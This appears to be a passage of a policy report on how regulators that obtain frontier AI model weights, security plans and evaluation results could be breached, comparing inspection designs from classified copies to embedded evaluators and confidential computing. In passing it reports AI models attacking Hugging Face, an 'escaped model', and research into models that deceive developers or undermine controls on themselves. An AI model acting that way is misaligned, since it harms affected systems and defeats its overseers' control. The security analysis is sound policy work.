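Pooling makes the worst outcome hundreds of times more likely. Separate stores nearly remove that danger, but they give a thief more places to try, which raises the chance of losing at least one model. One agency's stores would probably share staff and suppliers, making them less independent than assumed in the table.

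Whether a single store or separate stores are better depends on what the regulator holds. If the five models are about equally capable, a state that has stolen one gains much less from the other four, so a single store may be better. Training methods belong in separate stores because a thief could combine ideas from five companies. Descriptions of developers' defences do too, because each might help a thief break into a different network.

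The 10% figure for the single store could also be too low or too high. A store holding every leading model would be a much more valuable target, and states might save their best zero-days for it. But an agency could also spend on one store the money it would otherwise have split among five. If that cut the chance of a breach to 4%, the average number of models stolen would fall from 1.4 to about 1.2.

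Deleting each model before the next one arrives would avoid most of the problem, unless an intruder went unnoticed long enough to copy several in turn.

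## What regulators can obtain about frontier models and what a theft would cost

The harm from a break-in at a regulator depends on what the regulator holds. As of December 2026, governments get access to frontier models mostly by asking for it, and can legally demand mainly documents. No US or EU law expressly requires a developer to hand over model weights.

### Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished framework

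President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a framework through which developers could volunteer "covered frontier models" for review. A model is covered if the NSA's director decides that its hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get it ahead of the public. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

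The order does not mention weights, so "access" could mean sending requests to a model on the developer's servers or copying the whole model onto a government machine. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, assumes it means copying the model.

The framework presumably settles this, but the White House has not published it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House in August, reported that the models would be stored in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, which suggests that the government would hold a copy. But it also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, and limiting their access would make more sense if the model stayed on the developer's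 premises.

The order makes access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" but does not define "appropriate". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the security terms as "agreed-upon", so a developer with good lawyers may get better protection than its rivals. Outsiders can't tell how the terms compare with RAND's security levels. Detailed logs would at least help the government measure a loss, which OPM could not do after its own breach. But officials from several agencies will take part in each review, so an intruder will have more accounts to try.

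The Commerce Department has separate voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the agency's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Evaluators from other agencies can join through a task force. The announcement does not say whether all the testing is classified or whether the centre ever receives weights.

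Axios reported that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to add open-weight models, which anyone can download after release. Theft of an open-weight model from a regulator would harm its developer much less than theft of a closed one, because the thief would get the weights only a few weeks before the public.

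### How free developers are to refuse

The order says it creates no licensing requirement, and developers can legally decline a review. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Its main evidence is that the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models ten days after Trump signed the order. According to *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, Anthropic had to switch both off for all customers worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to stronger safety filters. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.

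A White House official disputed this account, telling CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The legal basis for the export controls is also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that a rule that would have put model weights on the export control list was rescinded in May 2025.

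Still, a developer that watched Anthropic lose its customers for more than two weeks would think hard before refusing a review. Developers might therefore find it harder to withdraw after an agency breach like the OCC's than the order's wording implies. The government also has powers it is not using. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the president can still demand information about commercial technology that matters to national security, as the Biden administration did under the Defense Production Act.

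The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, gives the government nothing to store. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. Neither account mentions a transfer of weights or a security standard for the auditors. The auditors will learn where each company's controls fail, so they may become targets, as OPM's contractors did.

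### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act compels the most disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation covers the model's architecture, its parameter count (how many numbers make up its weights), its training methods and the reasons for the main design choices. For the most powerful models, it also covers evaluation results. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

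The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act lets it request access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Lawyers could argue about whether that phrase covers a copy of the weights, but the Commission would not need one for most tests.

Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to request only what they strictly need, protect it with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete it once they no longer need it. The duty to delete is better than anything the US bank regulators promised in July 2026. But "adequate" is about as vague as the American "appropriate", and a separate EU regulation on the security of EU institutions leaves each institution to judge its own risks.

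Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recommends that the United States use this route, because the AI Office will soon receive reports that could help protect Americans. Sharing would probably have that benefit, but each government that receives a document gives intruders another target.

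### What California, New York and Britain receive

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, including how they secure unreleased weights, but they can remove passages that would reveal trade secrets or weaken their security. The developer keeps the full version. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally. It must protect those summaries from unauthorised access and share them only with staff who need them.

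New York's RAISE Act will require similar incident reports from 1 January 2027. Arnold and Llerena note that both laws, and one in Illinois, define a reportable incident the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its developer. State-backed hackers could therefore steal a developer's model weights without triggering a report, if nobody had yet been hurt. Even when a report is required, it needs little more than a date and a short summary.

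The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement and cannot require developers to submit them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. The second time, the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to wait until US officials had reviewed their new models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited *The Telegraph*.

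Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that officials made the request because they wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. They were apparently worried about what the models could do to US networks, and their reported explanation included no criticism of the institute's security. The institute is part of a government department and follows the government's general security rules, but its testing agreements with developers are not public.

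| Arrangement | Duty or voluntary | Do weights change hands? | Security the recipient must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 framework | Voluntary, with pressure | Unclear; reports mention storage | "Appropriate", on agreed terms; logs reported |
| US Commerce Department testing | Voluntary | Not public | Not public; classified testing possible |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No government access reported | None reported for auditors |
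| EU AI Act | Duty | Not expressly required | "Adequate and effective"; deletion after use |
| California SB 53 | Duty | No | Need-to-know access and protection for risk summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Duty from January 2027 | No | General state rules |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Not public | General government rules; agreements not public |

### Break-ins at the receiving bodies

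Intruders have recently breached several of these bodies or their parent institutions. Among the US agencies in the table or leading the new framework, Commerce, CISA and Treasury were all breached in 2023 or 2024. The executive order nevertheless made Treasury and CISA two of the framework's three lead agencies. The third, the NSA, has the most experience guarding secrets, which is another reason to keep any copy of a model on a classified network there. That would do little to protect documents sent to Treasury and CISA by ordinary email.

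The European Commission confirmed two intrusions in early 2026. On 30 January it found traces of an attack on the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. It said the intruders might have obtained some employees' names and phone numbers, but that it had found no compromised phones. It said it had cleaned the system within nine hours of finding the attack, but did not say how long the intruders had been inside. In March it confirmed an attack on the cloud infrastructure behind its public websites. Early findings suggested that the intruders had taken data from the sites, but the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected. It did not blame a state or report any loss of AI Office files in either announcement.

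### What each kind of secret is worth to a thief

How much a state gains from a theft depends on what it can already do for itself. The order in this table is a judgement, and it would change for different thieves.

| Information | What a state gains | When the value fades |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A model it can run and retrain without the developer's controls | As better models appear |
| Architecture and training methods | Better models of its own | As rivals discover the same methods |
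| Security plans | A better chance of breaking into the developer | When the developer changes its defences |
| Access to an unreleased model | Use of its abilities for as long as the access lasts | When testing ends, or at release |
| Evaluation results | Knowledge of what a model can do and which safeguards fail | When the developer fixes the safeguards |
| Incident reports | Little, as state laws now define them | Quickly |

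Weights come first because more states can use them. Only a few countries have the computing power and researchers to turn a description of a training method into a frontier model, but many could run a stolen model or buy one from the hackers who took it. The first two rows could swap places for a country that already has strong AI companies. Its own models may be only some months behind, so a stolen one would soon be out of date, while a better method would improve every model it trained afterwards. The EU's powers look more worrying in that case, because they cover methods, though they don't expressly cover weights.

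Access to an unreleased model is less useful to an intruder than its weights because the developer can cut off access. But the versions that testers use often lack full safeguards and may never become public. Even a few weeks of access to a model that is good at hacking could matter, because an intruder could look for software flaws before defenders had the same tool. The 30-day limit on US reviews helps less than it seems to, because an intruder who entered an agency as a review began would probably still be undetected when it ended. Mandiant's median time to discovery for espionage is about four times that limit.

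"Trusted partners" get models before the public does, which gives intruders more ways to reach those models. The government helps choose these partners, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the administration for publishing no selection criteria. It recommends publishing them and having federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, check the NSA's assessments. An outside check would make errors easier to catch, but one more organisation would hold the results.

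Evaluation results range from a single score to a full record of the test, which might include working attacks that the model produced. A rival government can learn from a score on a hacking test how far ahead an American company is and which company is most worth attacking. According to Coleman, the export controls placed on Anthropic in June 2026 reportedly followed a tip from Amazon to officials about how a user could get around the model's safeguards. If Amazon put that in writing, the message may have been short. Until Anthropic strengthened its filters, anyone who stole the message could have used it to get dangerous help from a model on public sale, without stealing the model itself.

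The executive order also created a store of secrets that come from using models. It told Treasury to lead a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The administration launched it in July. The clearinghouse may hold descriptions of flaws that have not yet been fixed. A thief could use these immediately, without running any AI model, and might learn about flaws in hundreds of products whose makers had never dealt with a regulator. The number of unfixed flaws will grow as AI finds more of them, unless repairs also speed up.

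### Why a short document can matter

A security plan can help an intruder steal a model, even though it contains no part of the model itself. It may show which products a developer relies on, who can approve access to the weights and which kinds of activity raise an alarm. QTFY's database already covers internet-facing systems, and a plan would add information about systems that the group can't see from outside. The manuals stolen from OPM may have served a similar purpose.

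A regulator that holds plans from every major developer could lose as much as one that holds a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has a 20% chance of stealing the model at each of five developers, and so steals one on average. If the stolen plans doubled each chance to 40%, the average would rise to two. Stealing the regulator's copy of a single model would add only 0.8 of a model, because a fifth of the time the state would have stolen that model from its developer anyway. Losing the plans would therefore be worse. If the plans raised each chance only to 25%, they would add a quarter of a model, and losing the copy would be much worse.

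How specific the plans are determines which of these cases is closer to the truth. An intruder who reads that two people must approve any use of the weights learns little that Anthropic has not already published, but would learn much more from a network diagram or a list of known weaknesses. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models are expected to describe their security measures to the AI Office, so how dangerous its files are will largely depend on the level of detail the Office accepts.

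A developer that learns its security plans have been stolen can change its defences, which makes the plans much less useful to the thief. It has no similar remedy for the other secrets; stolen weights, for example, keep working. Changing the defences depends on somebody telling the developer quickly, which the US rules on major incidents do not require.

Incident reports are at the bottom of the table because existing state laws require them to include so little. Arnold and Llerena want them to include much more. Their questions for OpenAI after its models attacked Hugging Face include how the company detected the breach, how long that took, whether it had secured its test environment properly and what weaknesses remained. A regulator needs those answers to judge a developer's safety, but most of them would also be useful to a spy. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to pass reports to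 governors, legislatures, the federal government and close allies, under clear confidentiality rules.

Some of their other proposals, meant mainly to lower the burden on companies, would also reduce the danger. A developer could send a simple notice at first and the full report only after resolving the incident, when many of the weaknesses it describes should be fixed. Companies could also combine several incidents into one anonymous report. A thief would then learn that some developer had taken weeks to notice an escaped model, but not which one. The regulator would not know either, so combined reports would be more useful for studying trends than for deciding whether a particular company is safe.

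## Inspecting frontier models without holding a copy

A regulator that keeps less on its own machines has less for an intruder to steal. There are at least five ways to test a frontier model, listed here in order of how much they leave on those machines, from most to least. Only the first gives the regulator custody of the weights.

| Design | What an intruder on the regulator's ordinary network could take | What the inspector can't easily check |
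|---|---|---|
| Copy on a classified network | Emails with the developer, unclassified reports | How the developer uses and monitors the model |
| Secure room at the developer | Findings, and any notes taken away | Whether the model in the room is the one on sale |
| Staff embedded at the developer | Findings, and any notes taken away | Whatever the developer rules out of scope |
| Remote queries | Login keys, test questions, results | The model's internals, and which model is answering |
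| Hardware that locks the weights in | Scores | Why the model passed or failed |

### A copy on a classified network

Under this design, the developer delivers the weights on an encrypted drive, and cleared staff load them onto machines with no link to the internet. The regulator can then do almost anything with the model, including retraining it to remove its safeguards. The regulator needs enough specialised chips on site to run a frontier model, and enough cleared staff who know how to run it.

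Separating systems from the internet would have blocked most of the entry routes described so far. BeyondTrust's support tool, the forged Microsoft tokens and the SolarWinds back door all depended on an internet connection, and the known losses in those cases were unclassified. Separation would not have protected ordinary email, which OCC examiners used to discuss banks' weaknesses.

This record probably flatters classified networks, because governments have good reasons not to announce losses on them. Two failures became public anyway.

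In 2008 somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the malware on the drive, and that it spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems. The military took more than a year to remove it and banned flash drives for a time. No public account shows that classified files got out. Malware on a separate network had no direct route to its controllers, so the separation may have protected the files even though it didn't prevent the infection. A regulator would still have to guard against infected drives, since somebody would carry a drive into the building for each new model.

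The other failure did more visible damage. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. It released one called EternalBlue the following April, and within a month North Korean hackers had used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Nobody has explained publicly how the group got the tools. An insider may have leaked them, in which case this was not a break-in, or NSA hackers may have left copies on an outside machine during an operation. The case is a good reason not to assume that secrets are safe with the NSA, but it is a weaker warning about model weights, because hacking tools have to leave the classified network to be useful and a model under test does not.

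I think a classified network is the safest place for a government copy, and much safer than an ordinary agency network. But a copy kept there is still a second copy, and it doesn't help the regulator see what the developer does with its own.

### RUSI's framework for outside access

If the weights stay with the developer, the regulator's accounts and papers are the main things left to steal. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the think tank RUSI with support from Google, classifies the risks of giving outsiders access to models. It draws on consultations with 39 experts, some from AI developers, mainly through three online workshops in late 2025. The framework covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but explicitly excludes government regulators. This exclusion matters because a regulator, unlike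 those groups, may keep records for years and need evidence for a fine.

The framework has seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from stolen know-how
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that stays open after the work ends

Hurel and colleagues rate these risks as low, medium or high for each type of access, from sending queries to controlling the servers. The paper's summary counts six types, but the body lists seven. They call the ratings indicative because developers and evaluators have disclosed few incidents.

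Some of the ratings are still useful to a regulator. Permission to read the weights carries a high risk of theft, but evaluation results also carry a high risk of accidental exposure. A regulator would hold those results under every design in the table. Stolen credentials and lingering access make all the other risks worse. This fits the government cases, in which intruders used a contractor's password at OPM, a supplier's key at Treasury and a service account at the OCC.

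The recommended controls include physical login keys, credentials that expire automatically and a check of the evaluator's own security before it gets access. That check would be awkward for a regulator, because the company would be assessing the agency that oversees it. But banks asked for something similar after the OCC breach, and it would give an agency a strong reason to fix its network before requesting access.

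### A secure room at the developer

Here the inspectors travel to where the model is kept. The developer sets aside a locked room with machines that can run the model, and the inspectors leave their phones outside and take away only what both sides have agreed they can. They can examine the weights directly, as they could with their own copy.

An intruder who spent a year inside the regulator's systems, as one did at OPM, would find no weights to take. The room also adds no second copy, so the developer's own risk stays roughly the same. Only the inspectors' notes would remain exposed. Inspectors could leave those in the room too, but a regulator that wants to fine a company has to prove its case and may need the documents. In July 2026, US bank regulators promised only to consider reading the most sensitive files at the bank, which kept open the option of taking documents away.

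Inspectors in the room also have to trust that they are testing the right model. They can partly check this by recording a hash, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. The hash reveals nothing useful to a thief, and the regulator can later compare it with the hash of the model on the developer's public servers. But developers often compress a model before putting it into service, which changes the hash even if nobody has cheated, and somebody still has to make sure that the server reports the correct hash.

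Inspectors working on site would also have to keep coming back. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it.

The developer might also record the tests, so classified questions would need a room and machines that the government had approved for them.

### Staff embedded at the developer

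Embedded inspectors stay for weeks or months and look at the company as well as the model. The best examples so far involve private evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company granted the access because it wants to be accountable for its safety decisions but can't publish everything behind them, such as details of its computing power and training.

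Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove confidential information. It used that right heavily in November, when METR reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, without payment, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers.

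OpenAI's arrangements are narrower: in November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined piece of work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment, a dispute procedure and a waiting period before publication. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

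If embedded inspectors work on the developer's laptops and leave their notes there, a break-in at their home agency yields little beyond finished reports. The intrusions at OPM, Treasury and the OCC would have done much less damage under this arrangement. But an inspector's login may give access to a large part of the company's systems, and evaluators are already targets. METR (2026) disclosed in August that, in March 2026, attackers had stolen a key it used to send requests to public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, and it treated both incidents as near-misses.

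### How much the developer can steer an inspection

Inspectors who rely on a company for desks, logins and permission to publish may see mostly what the company wants them to see. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, by early December, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its access during the pilot and that it might therefore reach no definite finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of assessors but pointed out that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

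Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

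In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers need to see and debate the evidence about the risk that people lose control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it. Safety standards can't rest on the private judgement of a few inspectors. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, refused to supply the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The refusal kept a valuable document out of one more public body's files, which is the aim of inspection without custody, but the committee had to take METR's word for the evidence.

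One reply is that inspectors outside the company see even less. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the worst behaviour may appear while a company is still using a model internally, and that the danger depends partly on how the company monitors the model. The problem behind the attack on Hugging Face began well before the model was finished, so on this account tests of the finished model could not have caught it, even if a regulator had received its own copy just before release.

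Inspectors can also publish the limits of their work. Before starting, Apollo insisted on the right to do so, and METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Reports don't always need heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that none of the redacted material was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. The amount of redaction may depend on the subject, since rivals would learn more from figures on research speed than from findings about misbehaving models.

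Gyges's point about authority is the best of these criticisms, but it applies more to a nonprofit working at a company's invitation than to a regulator that can impose fines. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so even a regulator would have to write those standards and hire enough people to use them. A copy of the weights would be a poor substitute for embedded inspection, because it would not contain most of what an inspector learns about a company.

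### Remote queries through a controlled interface

Remote testing is cheaper. The developer gives the regulator an account, and the regulator sends test questions and records the answers. The regulator may see only the final answers, which researchers call black-box access. The developer may also share the model's raw reasoning or let the regulator retrain the model.

A regulator that inspects a model without holding a copy still holds keys, questions and results. The intruders at Treasury took staff passwords, and similar intruders at an AI regulator might find a key and use it to access an unreleased model. The developer could cancel the key, but only after learning of the theft, which took Anthropic about two weeks in the case of Mythos Preview. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft through queries as medium, because a thief with enough answers can train an imitation. Capping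 the number of requests would slow this.

Querying a model can provide good evidence of what it does. If a regulator sets 300 hacking tasks and the model fails every one, the regulator can be 95% confident that the success rate on tasks of that kind is below about 1%. But the result applies only to the version behind the interface, with whatever filters the developer has switched on, and a thief who stole the weights could remove those filters. A dishonest developer might also recognise the regulator's account and give it a more cautious model. The regulator could catch this by repeating some tests from ordinary customer accounts, but only after the model is released.

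### Hardware that locks the weights in

Confidential computing could in principle protect both the developer's and the regulator's secrets. The processor keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's administrator can't read them. Before either side sends anything, the processor issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. The developer then sends encrypted weights, the regulator sends encrypted questions, and the program releases only the results that both have agreed to release.

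An intruder with an administrator's powers, like those at OPM and the OCC, would get nothing from such a machine if it worked as designed. The limit on output is a strong protection by itself. If each test released 1,000 scores of 32 bits, an intruder who hid stolen data in the scores would need 250 million tests to extract one terabyte of weights. But a 4,000-character description of a training method would fit in the scores from a single test, so the training documents should stay off the machine.

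The weak point is trust in the chip's maker. Anyone who stole the keys that sign attestations could make a compromised machine appear secure, much as Storm-0558 forged login tokens with Microsoft's key. In October 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to show that someone with physical access to a server could extract such keys from Intel and AMD processors, so the machine would still need to be kept in a guarded building.

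Scores alone also give an inspector limited information. A model might score zero because it lacks the ability, because it refused, or because a test tool broke. The inspector would need to read some of the answers to find out which, but each answer released reveals a little more about the model.

Suitable chips are already on sale, but a complete system that a regulator could rely on is not. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what the field most needs to work on. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth.

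### Checking one claim in two ways

Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of 2, as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). A regulator might well want to check a claim like this, because a developer whose models greatly speed up its research could build models with dangerous abilities before anyone had prepared for them.

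With remote queries, a regulator could give successive models the same tasks and measure how quickly the scores rose. METR did a similar calculation from Anthropic's own capability index and estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. AI can speed up progress, but so can more staff or computing power, and the regulator would have to report that it couldn't separate these causes using the scores. AI's contribution could be anywhere from a factor of 1, if it caused none of the increase, to 1.9 on the central estimate, or 2.8 at the top of the interval, if it caused all of it.

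Embedded inspectors could produce a better estimate. METR's team saw internal data on headcount, computing power and the use of AI, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. A rough calculation from that guess puts AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.7, with a range of 1.4 to 2.4. The range still includes 2, but it is narrower and based on evidence about what caused the acceleration.

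The team also read the private version of Anthropic's report, which was less confident than the public one. Brinsa quotes the private version as calling it "plausible" that the company did exceed a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Remote queries would not have revealed Anthropic's own doubts.

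What an intruder could steal from the regulator would also depend on the type of inspection. After remote testing, an intruder would find scores, questions and perhaps a working key. After an embedded inspection, it would depend on where the inspectors kept their notes, which would contain the figures that Anthropic redacted to keep them from its rivals. If the notes had stayed on Anthropic's machines, the intruder would find only the report. If the inspectors had brought them back to support a formal decision, the intruder could steal figures that Anthropic had refused to show a committee of Parliament. A full copy of the weights on a classified network would not have helped to check this claim, because weights don't record how many people, or how much help from AI, it took to make them.
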